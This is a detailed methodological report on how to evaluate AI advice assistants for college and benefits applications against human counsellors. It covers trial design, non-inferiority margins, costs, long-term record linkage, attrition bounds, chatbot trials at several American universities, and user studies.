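A survey of the first year group, which 56% of students answered, suggests that advisers led students to apply to more colleges (about 13 instead of 10) and made them more likely to go through their financial aid offers with someone (84%, compared with 67% of the control group). Advisers had little room to raise the share of students who applied to college or filled in the federal financial aid form, because 99% and 97% of respondents in the control group had done so. Colleges accepted a similar share of applications from both groups.

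This is discouraging for an assistant that only fills in forms, because students would use it after choosing where to apply. Nearly everyone in the control group completed the forms without it. The tool would save students time and might lead them to apply to more colleges, but in the V-SOURCE trial extra applications did not clearly raise enrolment. To reproduce Bottom Line's results, an assistant would probably have to point out that a college on the student's list is expensive and graduates few of its students, suggest better ones, and help compare the offers, and the student would have to take the advice. Help with forms may matter more for benefits, where more people give up partway through applying.

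In *Navigating the college choice process* (2025), a summary from the American Economic Association, Castleman suggests that human-centred help may have much larger effects than "AI-first" help. The trial shows that intensive human help can work, but it had no AI group. Barr and Castleman also point out that most attempts to help students with information alone have had little or no effect. Those attempts mainly used messages and reminders, however, and a chatbot that can discuss a student's own list of colleges might do better.

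### Good advice, happy clients and better results

There are several ways to compare an assistant with a counsellor, and they can produce different results. One is to have experts rate written advice without knowing who or what wrote it, as the reviewers in Colorado did with questions for benefit claimants. This is quick, catches factual errors and prevents prejudice for or against AI. But it favours whichever adviser writes more, and it misses most of what a counsellor does in an hour of conversation. Another way is to have clients do the rating. In *Comparing Large Language Model AI and Human-Generated Coaching Messages* (2025), 87 adults in a weight-loss trial rated how helpful they found ten messages. They could tell whether a message appealed to them but were not experts on whether it was sound.

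Clients' satisfaction with a whole conversation is a better guide to whether they will come back, but it can be a poor guide to whether the advice changes anything. For *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) recruited 600 people online, 150 of them to act as advisers. The other 450 had to decide how much of a £97 lottery prize they might win to give to a malaria charity. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss the decision first with ChatGPT-5.5, to discuss it first with one of the human advisers, or to decide without a discussion.

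People rated the chatbot's advice as more convincing and of higher quality than the human advisers', by about 0.9 standard deviations on each measure. The chatbot endorsed the person's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. But average donations were £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences could be due to chance. The trial was too small to rule out that the chatbot reduced donations by as much as £10. The human advisers were ordinary participants with no training, and there is no correct amount to donate, so the experiment cannot show which source gives better advice.

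In *A randomised controlled comparison*, De Haan, Terblanche and Nowack (2026) randomly assigned 114 managers, nearly all from one international education company, to a professional human coach, a chatbot or a waiting list. The coaches had an average of 14.5 years' experience and offered four one-hour video calls. The chatbot worked by text on WhatsApp and combined a fixed script with questions from a language model. After a month, managers rated their success on the first of two goals they had set themselves. The average score was 0.65 with a human coach, 0.55 with the chatbot and 0.50 on the waiting list. Only the managers with human coaches scored significantly higher than those on the waiting list.

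De Haan and colleagues compared each kind of coaching with the waiting list, so their tests don't show whether the human coaches clearly outperformed the chatbot. A rough calculation from their figures gives the human coaches an advantage of 0.10 for the first goal and 0.13 for the second, each with a margin of error of about 0.12. The evidence therefore slightly favours the human coaches.

The two groups also received unequal amounts of coaching. Twelve of the 37 managers in the chatbot group made little or no use of it, compared with one of the 38 with a human coach, and chatbot sessions averaged only 18 minutes. More time with the chatbot was not associated with greater success, which is another reason to be wary of using minutes to measure coaching. Managers may also have been disappointed to get the chatbot when they knew that colleagues had a human coach. *Artificial intelligence vs.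 human coaches* tested a similar effect by putting a human coach behind an animated avatar that clients took for an AI. According to de Haan and colleagues, believing that the coach was an AI did not change how effective the coaching was.

In education, the nearest comparison comes from tutoring. Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes* describes a trial with 165 British students aged 13 to 15 that randomly assigned each maths session to a human tutor, Google's LearnLM or pre-written hints. Human tutors checked LearnLM's messages and could edit them before students saw them. Eedi, which runs the platform, reports that students then corrected their mistake 93.0% of the time with LearnLM and 91.2% with a human tutor alone. This is encouraging for supervised AI, but it doesn't show how LearnLM would have done without supervision. It is also much easier to check whether a student has fixed an algebra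 mistake than whether they have chosen the right college.

None of these trials measured offers, enrolment, jobs or benefits paid, and no published randomised comparison of a language model with human advisers seems to have done so. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Career Guidance in Kenya*, a registered trial, should come closer. It is designed to compare guidance from people, AI and both among about 4,000 jobseekers, with employment as one of its main outcomes.

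### Showing that an assistant is good enough

Most trials test for superiority, or whether one option is better than another. The assistant is judged superior if the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference (assistant minus counsellor) lies above zero. But an assistant that costs much less than a counsellor might be worth offering even if it is slightly worse. A non-inferiority trial tests whether it is worse by no more than a margin fixed in advance. The assistant is judged non-inferior if the whole interval lies above minus that margin.

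These invented results use a margin of 1.6 percentage points:

| Assistant minus counsellor (points) | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| +2.0 | +0.5 to +3.5 | Better |
| −0.3 | −1.3 to +0.7 | Not inferior |
| −1.2 | −1.5 to −0.9 | Worse, but within the margin |
| −1.0 | −4.0 to +2.0 | Inconclusive |
| −4.0 | −5.5 to −2.5 | Worse by more than the margin |

Developers are most likely to misreport the fourth result. The difference is not statistically significant, so a developer might announce that the assistant is "as good as a counsellor", even though it could be 4 points worse. Any trial can produce a non-significant difference if it has few enough participants.

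The margin should depend on how much good the counsellor does. Bottom Line's advisers raised the share of students with a degree by 7.6 percentage points, with an interval from 3.3 to 11.9. A cautious evaluator would assume an effect of only 3.3 points, since the true effect could be that low. An assistant that did 3.3 points worse than these advisers might then be no better than the usual help, so the margin has to be smaller. A common rule is to require the new option to keep at least half of the benefit, which gives a margin of about 1.6 points.

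That margin would allow up to 16 fewer degrees per 1,000 students in exchange for a cheaper service. Statistics can't settle whether this trade is fair, so students and counsellors should have a say in it before the trial starts. A trial would also need roughly 15,000 students in each group to have a good chance of meeting the margin. A developer might prefer a margin of 5 points, which would need far fewer students, but an assistant with no effect could then pass.

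The calculation also assumes that the counsellors in the new trial are as good as Bottom Line's. If they instead had 300 students each and added almost nothing to what students would do anyway, a useless assistant would match them. V-SOURCE's remote advisers, for example, had no detectable effect on enrolment, so matching them would have shown very little about an assistant's value. A carelessly run trial can cause the same problem, because if students miss their appointments, the counsellors' results get worse and become easier to match. In a superiority trial, such carelessness usually makes success harder.

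A trial can also mislead if it compares an assistant only with a weak alternative. *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné, 2026) randomly assigned 517 working adults to set career goals with an AI coach, with a written questionnaire on the same topics, or with no support. Two weeks later, the 323 who remained in the analysis rated their progress on a seven-point scale, averaging 3.45 with the AI coach, 3.34 with the questionnaire and 3.02 with no support. The AI coach clearly beat no support, but not the questionnaire, which is much simpler to provide. Even so, immediately after setting their goals, people who used the AI coach were far more satisfied than those who used the questionnaire.

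A plain form can even do slightly better than a chatbot. Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, analysed conversations from a trial that compared a career-reflection chatbot with an online journal that asked nearly identical questions. In the larger of the trial's two studies, the chatbot's users ended a little less committed to their career plans and a little more doubtful than the journal's users. The users it pressed most often to decide had the most doubts, though it may have pressed them more because they were hesitant.

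### A trial with four groups

A trial could avoid many of these problems by assigning students at random to one of four groups: the usual help, the assistant, a counsellor, or a counsellor who has the assistant. These invented figures give the share who earn a degree:

| | No extra counsellor | Counsellor |
|---|---|---|
| **No assistant** | 47% | 55% |
| **Assistant** | 49% | 58% |

A school that can't afford counsellors would look at the first column, where the assistant adds 2 points to the usual help. A school thinking of replacing its counsellors with the assistant would compare 49% with 55%, a loss of 6 points. A school that intends to keep its counsellors would look at the second column, where the assistant adds 3 points. The usual-help group also shows whether the counsellors were effective.

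In this example the assistant helps more with a counsellor present, perhaps because the counsellor notices its mistakes. In other cases it could help less, if the assistant and the counsellor mostly give the same advice. A trial large enough to measure the assistant's effect with and without a counsellor may still be too small to tell which effect is larger, because the difference between two effects is less certain than either of them.

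Counsellors should have the same caseload with and without the assistant. Otherwise, a school might give counsellors with the assistant twice as many students, and the trial could not separate the benefit of the tool from the harm of shorter meetings. Testing whether an assistant lets a counsellor serve more students equally well requires a separate group.

If each counsellor uses the tool with only some students, what they learn from it will carry over to their other students, as may have happened in Colorado. If different counsellors work in each group, one group may get better counsellors, so the trial needs many counsellors, assigned at random. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers who used an algorithm, recommends assigning advisers to students at random to separate the effect of their judgement from the effect of the tool. It also suggests recording what the algorithm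 produced and how advisers used it.

In the field test in *CAIA in Practice* (2026), 34 professional online counsellors used an AI support system, but trained students played the clients, so there were no real client outcomes to compare.

### What an extra degree costs

The cost of one additional degree is the cost per student offered help, divided by the increase in the share who graduate. Bottom Line's full programme cost $4,161 per student offered a place, in 2016 dollars, and raised the share with a degree within five years by 7.6 percentage points:

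$4,161 ÷ 0.076 ≈ $55,000 per additional degree

Given the margin of error on the effect, an additional degree could cost anywhere from about $35,000 to $126,000. Barr and Castleman think the advice before college produced most of the gain. If it produced all of it, the relevant cost is $2,145 and an additional degree costs about $28,000. Only the advice before college can affect enrolment at a four-year college, so each additional enrolment costs $2,145 ÷ 0.091, or about $24,000. By comparison, AEA reports that financial aid programmes typically produce less than 0.01 additional degrees per $1,000, or more than $100,000 per degree.

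Nobody has measured an assistant's effect on degree completion, so the figures in the first row of this table are invented. They are a cost of $20 per student and a gain of 0.2 percentage points.

| For 1,000 students | Total cost | Additional degrees | Cost per additional degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant (invented) | $20,000 | 2 | $10,000 |
| Bottom Line | $4.2 million | 76 | $55,000 |

The assistant is more than five times as cost-effective, but 74 fewer students graduate with it than with Bottom Line's help. For a school with money for either, those 74 degrees would cost $4.14 million, or about $56,000 each, which may well be worth paying. The size of the assistant's advantage also depends on leaving out staff time. If a counsellor earning $40 an hour spends one hour checking each student's results, the assistant's cost per additional degree rises from $10,000 to $30,000.

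Both rows leave out what colleges spend on teaching the extra students and assume that those students took nobody else's place. Barr and Castleman think displacement was small, because colleges with above-median graduation rates account for 59% of enrolment and tend to grow by about 4.4% for every 10% rise in applications. That is only a correlation, and colleges that have already decided to expand may recruit more applicants. If half of the extra graduates displaced someone who would otherwise have earned a degree, the cost of each additional degree would double, to about $110,000.

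## Following applicants for years

Longitudinal tracking means following the same people over time. Researchers can't calculate the cost of an extra degree until students have had time to earn one, and Bottom Line's researchers waited about six years. In that time, people move house, change their names and stop answering emails, so the main difficulty is finding out what happened to everyone in the trial, including those who lost interest in the assistant after a week.

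### Choosing the people and the dates

The evaluator should fix the cohort, the list of people to follow, at the moment of assignment. *The Missing Manual* (Dynarski, Hemelt and Hyman, 2013), a guide to American enrolment data, explains how a list made later can mislead. States usually look up college records only for students who finished high school. Suppose a new ninth-grade curriculum leads some likely dropouts to stay until graduation. If few of these extra graduates go on to college, the curriculum will seem to have lowered the college enrolment rate. An evaluation that followed only people who submitted an application would have the same flaw.

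The evaluator also needs to choose the measurement dates in advance, because a gap between the groups can be large in one month and almost gone in the next. A college trial might use these:

| Date | What to measure | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| First autumn after high school | Enrolment and type of college | Students who soon drop out |
| Second autumn | Whether students are still enrolled | Whether they finish |
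| Four years | Degrees earned on time | Students who take longer |
| Six years | Degrees | Debt and later earnings |

The evaluator should count follow-up time from assignment or from the expected end of high school. If the count started when each person applied, an assistant that led people to apply earlier would also change when the evaluator measured their results.

### Linking to enrolment records

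Surveys lose people who don't respond, and only 56% of students answered Bottom Line's. Administrative records, which an organisation keeps for its own purposes, avoid much of this loss. The main source for American colleges is the National Student Clearinghouse, the nonprofit whose records Bottom Line's researchers used. It began in 1993 as a way to confirm that borrowers were still students and did not yet have to repay their loans. This helps explain why it has good data on enrolment dates but no record of the credits students earn.

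The process is simple if the evaluator has prepared for it. According to J-PAL's *National Student Clearinghouse StudentTracker Data*, a guide from a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, the evaluator sends a file with at least each student's first name, last name and date of birth. An evaluator who never collected dates of birth may be unable to use the service. The Clearinghouse matches the file to its records, usually within about five working days. It does not correct misspelt names, and it will not supply a list of students who fit a description. Researchers also have to sign a data use agreement, comply with federal privacy law and show that they have a relationship with the students or a right to use their information. The standard option for researchers costs $500 to set up, plus a fee for each file that depends on the number of records and is at least $425.

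Evaluators should ask for consent before the lottery. Applicants who have just learned they will get the assistant may be more willing to agree than those who have learned they won't, and the two groups would then differ from the start. Evaluators should state on the consent form which records they will look up, for how many years, and when they will delete the names. Until then, they can keep the names in a separate file, linked to the results only by a code.

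Records also arrive late. Colleges have 45 days to submit their data, so autumn enrolments are usually available in late November and spring degrees by the end of June. The National Student Clearinghouse had data from only 49.4% of participating colleges by 25 September 2025, according to its *Preliminary Fall Report Shows Steady Undergraduate Enrollment Growth*. An evaluator who requested a match that week could have recorded many enrolled students as not enrolled. The National Student Clearinghouse (2025) also had to correct a preliminary report, based on half of colleges, that had counted some first-year students as high school students taking college classes. Later data showed that first-year enrolment had risen.

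Researchers need other records to track jobs and benefits. American states hold quarterly earnings data for unemployment insurance, but each state's data leave out most self-employed people and anyone who has moved to another state. Benefits agencies have records of whom they paid and how much.

### Students whom the records miss

A student without a match looks exactly like a student who never enrolled. The college may not report to the Clearinghouse, the student or college may have blocked the record under privacy law, or the name may differ from the one in the file. All of these errors turn enrolled students into apparent non-students, so they shrink the measured effect:

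measured effect = true effect × share of enrolled students whom the records show

If an assistant raises enrolment by 5 percentage points and the records cover 90% of enrolled students, the measured effect is 4.5 points. Dynarski and colleagues point out that evaluators can correct this by dividing by the coverage rate, provided that coverage is the same in both groups. A lottery makes the groups alike at the start, but coverage may then differ if the assistant changes which colleges students choose. If it leads 5 in every 100 students to switch from a college the records omit to one they cover, enrolment will seem to rise by 5 points, although no additional students have enrolled.

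This could easily happen, because coverage is uneven. In 2011 the database covered over 99% of enrolment at public four-year colleges but 48% at for-profit ones. The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Working With Our Data* warns that those rates are out of date and gives newer ones by state and type of college. But gaps remain. According to its *Methodological Notes* (2026), the Center bases its figures for historically Black colleges on a panel that submitted data in each of the last three years, and only 62% of those colleges are in it. An assistant that introduced more students to these colleges might appear to reduce enrolment.

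At one large public university in Michigan, the share of blocked records rose from 8.5% to 24.2% in about a year. Dynarski and colleagues therefore recommend submitting the same list several times and combining the results, since a record visible one year may be hidden the next. They also found that resubmitting unmatched students under common variants of their first names, such as Chris for Christopher, would raise the match rate by about 1 percentage point. Degrees were harder to trace than enrolment. In Michigan in 2011–12, the database included only about 81% of the degrees earned by students whose enrolment it had recorded, so researchers measuring degrees in a trial should also ask the main colleges for their records.

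### How much missing people could change the result

Attrition is the loss of people whose outcomes the evaluator never learns. It can happen when a trial has no enrolment database and its staff have to contact students to find out whether they enrolled.

| | Offered the assistant | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned | 500 | 500 |
| Traced | 400 | 350 |
| Traced and enrolled | 240 (60% of those traced) | 196 (56% of those traced) |
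| Enrolled, if no missing student did | 48.0% of 500 | 39.2% of 500 |
| Enrolled, if every missing student did | 68.0% of 500 | 69.2% of 500 |

Among the students traced, the assistant's group is 4 points ahead. In the worst case for the assistant, none of its 100 missing students enrolled and all 150 missing controls did. The enrolment rates would then be 48.0% with the assistant and 69.2% without it, an effect of about −21 points. In the best case, the reverse happened, and the rates would be 68.0% and 39.2%, an effect of about +29 points. The range is 50 points wide because its width is the sum of the shares missing from the two groups, 20% and 30%. If the staff had traced 95% of each group, the range would be 10 points wide.

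The extremes are unlikely, and Lee (2005), in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, proposed a way to get a narrower range. The staff traced 80% of the assistant's group and 70% of the controls. Perhaps the assistant kept some students in touch who would otherwise have disappeared. If so, these extra students make up 10 of every 80 traced in the assistant's group, or 50 of the 400, but nobody knows which 50. The evaluator therefore removes 50 students in the two most extreme ways:

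- If all 50 had enrolled, 190 of the remaining 350 enrolled (54.3%), and the effect is −1.7 points.
- If none of them had, 240 of the remaining 350 enrolled (68.6%), and the effect is +12.6 points.

This range applies only to students whom the staff would have traced in either group. It also assumes that the offer never makes anyone harder to trace, which would be false if some students blocked the trial's number because the assistant sent too many messages. Even these narrower bounds don't show whether the assistant helped, and chance adds further uncertainty. Ferman and Ponczek observe that bounds of this kind are often too wide because they rely on fewer assumptions about the people who are missing.

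Some reviewers of research set a limit on attrition instead. The Office of Population Affairs (2023), a US government agency, describes a standard that allows the share of people missing to differ between the groups by about 6 percentage points when 10% are missing overall, and by about 4 points when 30% are. The example has 25% missing and a gap of 10 points, so it would fail. The best remedy is to trace more people. If money is short, the staff can choose 50 of the 250 missing students at random and work hard to find them, since those 50 can represent the rest.

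### Chatbots at Georgia State and East Carolina

The longest follow-up of any chatbot for applicants and students comes from studies at American universities. The chatbots in these studies sent text messages about deadlines and used machine learning to match questions to prepared answers. They passed questions they could not match to staff. Unlike language models, they did not generate their own text.

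The first trial took place at Georgia State University between April and August 2016. It tested whether a chatbot called Pounce could reduce "summer melt", in which students accept a college place in spring but don't arrive in autumn. Pounce had access to the university's records, so it reminded students only about tasks they had not finished. The trial covered 7,489 students, roughly 78% of those admitted, who had given a US mobile number and agreed to receive texts. A lottery assigned half of them to the chatbot.

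Among the 1,948 students who had already committed to Georgia State, 84.6% of the control group enrolled there on time. The chatbot raised that rate by 3.3 percentage points (margin of error ±3.1), cutting summer melt by about a fifth. Students with the chatbot were also more likely to send in their final transcript and accept a loan. As the researchers had expected, the chatbot made no detectable difference to enrolment among students who had not committed.

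The researchers also checked the Clearinghouse for students who had enrolled elsewhere. Enrolment at any college rose by only 1.4 points among committed students, which could be due to chance. More than half of Georgia State's gain therefore seems to have come from students who would otherwise have gone to another college, many of them to a two-year one. Keeping to the path they had chosen may still have been good for them. But if the researchers had used only the university's own records, they would have thought the chatbot more than twice as effective at getting people into college.

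In *Proactive student support using artificially intelligent conversational chatbots* (2020), Nurshatayeva, Page and colleagues tried to repeat the result at two colleges in North Carolina in 2018. At East Carolina University, they randomly assigned 4,442 students who intended to enrol. The chatbot raised the share who accepted a loan by 3.6 percentage points, from 55%, but had no detectable effect on enrolment and probably did not raise it by more than 1 percentage point. There was little room for improvement, because 93% of the control group enrolled. The messages also started only in July, when most students had finished most of the tasks.

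Results were better among the 849 students who would be the first in their family to attend college. Loan acceptance rose by 7.8 points and enrolment by 3.4 points, from 89%. The enrolment gain is weak evidence because its margin of error is about 3.9 points. Whether the loans helped is also hard to judge from one summer's data. A loan might let a student work fewer hours and finish a degree, or leave a student who drops out with a debt, and only a longer follow-up could show which happened.

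The second college, Lenoir Community College, could not run a robust experiment because it had mobile numbers for only a small fraction of its incoming students. Its chatbot was not linked to the student database, so staff had to draw up lists by hand, and a single round of messages could take them three to five hours. Courses started throughout the year, each with its own payment deadline, so a tuition reminder needed several versions. Staff came to like the chatbot after about six months, but without a control group the college could not measure its effect.

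Two later, larger trials followed 13,657 and 11,561 students who were already at college. Page, Meyer and colleagues (2024) report in *Conditions Under Which College Students Can be Responsive to Text-based Nudging* that messages worked best when they were about a specific, urgent administrative task and went only to students who needed to do it.

### Four years at Northridge

Mata, Russell and Page (2026) followed students for much longer in *Scaling student support with conversational artificial intelligence*. California State University, Northridge, gave a chatbot called CSUNny to a randomly chosen half of its entering classes of 2018 and 2019. The analysis covers four years of college and compares 4,361 students who had the chatbot with 4,347 who received only the usual emails and notices. CSUNny sent an average of 78 rounds of messages a year, including deadline reminders, invitations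 and good wishes before exams.

| Outcome | Control group | Change with the chatbot (points) | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered for classes by 16 August* | 31.5% | +34.1 | ±7.6 |
| Registered by 15 September* | 97.7% | +2.2 | ±1.6 |
| Enrolled in the second term | 94.5% | +0.1 | ±1.0 |
| Enrolled in the eighth term | 67.6% | +0.4 | ±2.0 |
| Graduated within four years | 19.0% | +0.5 | ±1.6 |

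*Among 621 students who had not registered when the first reminder went out on 31 July 2018.

The reminder had a very large effect for two weeks, but a month later nearly everyone in the control group had registered too. Judging by the published margins of error, the remaining gap is about eight students. Registering early still has some value, because it helps students plan and the university staff its classes. But an evaluation that stopped in mid-August would have greatly overstated the chatbot's importance.

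Mata and colleagues also found that reminders about a summer preparation course raised sign-ups by 11 points after one message and 20 after the second. These figures are less certain, because adjusting for students' backgrounds reduced them from 14.5 and 24.6 points, and adjustment should make little difference when a lottery has made the groups alike.

The chatbot had no detectable effect on credits, grades, persistence (staying enrolled) or graduation. Mata and colleagues calculate that the trial could detect effects of 0.05 standard deviations or more, and conclude that a meaningful effect is unlikely. For graduation, 0.05 standard deviations is about 2 percentage points, which is small by the standards of education research but may be large for something so cheap. At Georgia State the software cost $7 to $15 per student per year. At $15, or $60 over four years, a gain of 1 percentage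 point in the graduation rate would mean one extra degree for every $6,000 spent on software. The Northridge trial can't rule out a gain of that size.

Four years is also early to count degrees at Northridge. Only 19% of the control group had graduated by then, and at least another 48% had enrolled in the eighth term but not yet graduated. Counting again after six years would give a much better estimate of the chatbot's effect on degrees.

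The trial also cannot show whether the chatbot's messages in the spring and summer before college reduced summer melt, because everyone in the main analysis had enrolled for the first term. Students may also have shared messages with the control group. When the pandemic began in March 2020, Northridge extended the chatbot to about 10,000 continuing students, leaving out only the control group and students about to graduate. Many controls therefore had friends who received it. In a related study of a chatbot for a single course, an estimated 10–30% of messages or information reached the control group through sharing. If 30% of controls at Northridge got the full benefit, a true effect of 2 points would have looked like 1.4. Mata and colleagues think sharing was less common across a whole university, but they could not measure it.

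The university's scattered records also made targeted reminders harder to send. The registrar's office ran the chatbot, but the financial aid office knew who had not applied for aid, so each targeted reminder required one office to send another a list. Targeted messages fell from 36% of all rounds in the first year to 6% in the last. The trial's long-run results are therefore better evidence about general announcements than about the targeted reminders that seem to work best. The split in records also kept Mata and colleagues from evaluating most of the targeted messages that Northridge did send, including those about financial aid. An evaluator can avoid this by saving, on the day each message goes out, a list of everyone in both groups who met the criteria for receiving it.

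### What carries over to language models

The value of a reminder depends on its timing, on who sends it and on whether the student still has the task to do. It makes little difference whether a person or a language model wrote it. An application assistant that knows a student's unfinished tasks and sends a text before the deadline could therefore have similar results, with large effects on punctuality and perhaps a small one on enrolment. An assistant that students have to open themselves could not achieve this, because the students most likely to miss a deadline may also be the least likely to ask about it. Any software that sends reminders would still need phone numbers and shared records.

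The trials provide much less evidence about accuracy. Staff at Northridge had approved the chatbot's answers in advance, while a language model can invent a deadline that nobody has checked. The trials also provide little evidence about the most ambitious uses, such as discussing which college to choose or comparing offers of financial aid. CSUNny did neither, so its lack of effect on degrees is not evidence that an assistant that did would fail. Georgia State's gain doesn't show that such an assistant would succeed, either.

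Low opt-out rates also call for caution, because ignoring a text takes even less effort than opting out. No more than 4% of Northridge students left the service in any year, which Mata and colleagues interpret as a sign that students valued it. Repeated use of a language-model assistant that people have to open would be better evidence of continued interest.

### Effects that fade and effects that come late

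The gap in registration at Northridge closed because the control group caught up. An effect can also fade because people tire of the tool. In *Why Aren’t Text Message Interventions Designed to Boost College Success Working at Scale?*, an article in *Behavioral Scientist*, one of the researchers behind the early text-message trials recalls that schools and colleges rarely sent texts in the early 2010s. Now that shops and dentists send them too, a text may attract less attention. For chatbots in education, Mata and colleagues cite one review in which effects diminished over time and another in which they grew with longer use.

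Assigning a new group each year helps explain why an effect is fading. Suppose that among people assigned in 2027, an assistant raises the share who meet their deadlines by 6 percentage points in the first year, 4 in the second and 2 in the third. The evaluator could not tell why from this group alone. If the groups assigned in 2028 and 2029 also gain 6 points in their first year, people are probably losing interest or no longer need the help. If those groups gain only 4 and 2 points in their first year, the cause is more likely something that changed for everyone, such as better free chatbots that the control group can also use.

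Other effects appear late, such as degrees that follow from a better choice of college, or debts from benefits paid in error. Ending a trial early because the first results show no effect would be a mistake unless the assistant had no plausible way to affect later outcomes, though early signs of harm could justify stopping. Long follow-up also lets evaluators check whether their surrogate outcomes predicted the final ones.

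### Recording what each applicant saw

CSUNny changed a good deal in four years, even though people wrote its messages. A language-model assistant can change overnight, when the company behind the model updates it or a developer rewrites an instruction. If a trial finds more degrees in 2033 among people who used an assistant in 2027, the result will be hard to use unless someone recorded what the assistant was like in 2027. The developer should keep a log for every conversation:

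| What to record | Why |
|---|---|
| Exact version of the model, and its settings | A company may change the model without changing its name |
| The developer's standing instructions to the model (the system prompt) | One new line could stop it from recommending colleges |
| Dated copies of the source pages, and the passages retrieved | Colleges change their deadlines and overwrite old pages |
| The full text shown to the applicant, with the time | The same question can produce different answers |
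| Reminders sent, and who was eligible for them | Evaluators need to find the matching people in the control group |

Saving the text of each conversation matters most, because running the old question again in 2033 might not reproduce the answer, and the company may have withdrawn the model by then. If, from 3 to 10 November, the store of sources held an outdated deadline, the evaluator can also use the log to find everyone who saw it and check whether they applied late. Since the conversations may contain details of income, health or immigration status, the log needs the same protection as applicants' names, and a date for deletion.

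A log of which version each person used is not enough to compare the versions fairly. Suppose the model changes on 1 November, and the assistant's users do better than the control group by 5 points before that date and by 1 point after it. The new model may be worse, or the people who apply in November may differ from those who applied in September and benefit less from the assistant. To compare the versions fairly, the developer would have to keep both running for a while and assign users to them at random.

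Freezing the assistant for the whole trial would make the result easier to interpret, but it would leave applicants with an outdated tool, perhaps one with known faults. A reasonable compromise is to keep the model and instructions unchanged for one application season, while correcting the source pages and any dangerous errors as they come up and logging every correction. The developer can upgrade the assistant between seasons and assign a new group of applicants to each new version.

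## User studies: what people do with the advice

Conversation logs record what an assistant told each applicant, but not whether the applicant understood the advice, believed it or acted on it. User studies examine this step between the advice and the application. For example, a student may read the correct deadline but write down the wrong one, or a caseworker may know the right answer but abandon it because the assistant suggested a different one. User studies take weeks rather than years, so a developer can run one and fix any problems before starting a long trial.

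### Four kinds of study

| Kind of study | Question it answers | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion ratings | Do people like the assistant and find it clear? | Whether they make better decisions with it |
| Controlled tasks with known answers | Do people get more answers right with it? | Whether they would use it in real life |
| Observation of real use | Who uses it, what do they ask, and where do they get stuck? | What they would have done without it |
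| Field pilots | Does it fit into real work, and do people keep using it? | Small effects, or any effect if there is no control group |

Opinion ratings are quick to collect but easy to over-interpret. EZCollegeApp's ten raters mostly gave opinions, and the Colorado adjudicators liked a tool that did not detectably improve their drafts. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar gap between ratings and performance in an experiment with 80 people. Participants who saw explanations designed for users rated them easier to use and more useful than the other group rated standard explanations. But the two groups did not differ detectably in how accurately they judged the answers or how often they corrected mistakes.

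Ratings also depend on who gives them. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated chatbots' replies to patients' questions. The laypeople tended to find ChatGPT's replies harder to understand when the physicians rated them more accurate and complete. Fifteen raters are too few to show how common this is, but evaluators should collect ratings from both groups, because an accurate answer doesn't help someone who can't understand it.

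Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports several kinds of study of a chatbot that uses official guidance to answer questions about British government services, including benefits and visas. In the first pilot, 10,136 people asked it 23,838 questions. The team analysed 4,764 users' journeys, scored 1,084 answers, had 15 people keep diaries for a week and ran 99 sessions in which participants attempted five timed tasks.

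In real use, people sometimes phrased questions too ambiguously for the system to answer, a problem that a fixed set of test questions could easily have missed. The team therefore made the system ask for clarification. It now answers 88% of the questions within its scope, and the team rates 90% of its answers as accurate. If the 90% covers only questions that the system answered, about 79% of in-scope questions get an accurate answer.

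The satisfaction figures are much weaker evidence. The Government Digital Service reports that 73% of survey respondents found the app's assistant useful and 64% were satisfied, but only 45 of the app pilot's 641 users responded. With so few responses, the 73% has a margin of error of about 13 points, and the 93% of users who did not respond may have had a different opinion. The success rate on the timed tasks would be better evidence of whether people ended up with the right answer, but the team does not report it.

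### The Oxford study: good models, poor results

The clearest evidence of a gap between the information a model can give and what its users learn from it comes from medicine. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 British adults to imagine themselves in one or two of ten medical scenarios, such as that of a student who develops a severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they were considering. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

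The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. The control group could use anything they would normally use at home, and mostly used a search engine or the National Health Service's website. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
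|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of these models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Control group | better than people using a model | no detectable difference from people using a model |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of people with a model. If a third of the people with a model named one, then about 47% of the control group did.

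The 60-point gap in the first column probably overstates the problem. A response counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, so a model that lists several possibilities has an advantage over a person who names one or two. The question about level of care had only one right answer, and on it the models alone scored about 12 points higher than their users on average.

Both the models and the people using them missed relevant conditions. In conversation with people, the models mentioned a relevant condition about 69% of the time, compared with 95% when they received the whole scenario. People then often left out of their final answer a relevant condition that the model had mentioned. On average, the models mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Of the conditions that people listed, 38.7% were relevant, only slightly better than picking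 from the model's suggestions at random.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to find out why. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out important information, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. One person described gallstone pain without saying where it was, how bad it was or how often it came. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and the answers they got were also narrow.

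The models made mistakes too. Two people told GPT-4o they had a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o advised one to lie down in a dark room. It advised the other, who had also said that the headache came on suddenly, to seek emergency care, which was correct because the scenario involved bleeding around the brain. According to the University of Oxford's summary (2026), the models often mixed good and bad information, and users struggled to tell the two apart.

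Even so, people who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models for medical questions, so a survey alone would have made the model look helpful.

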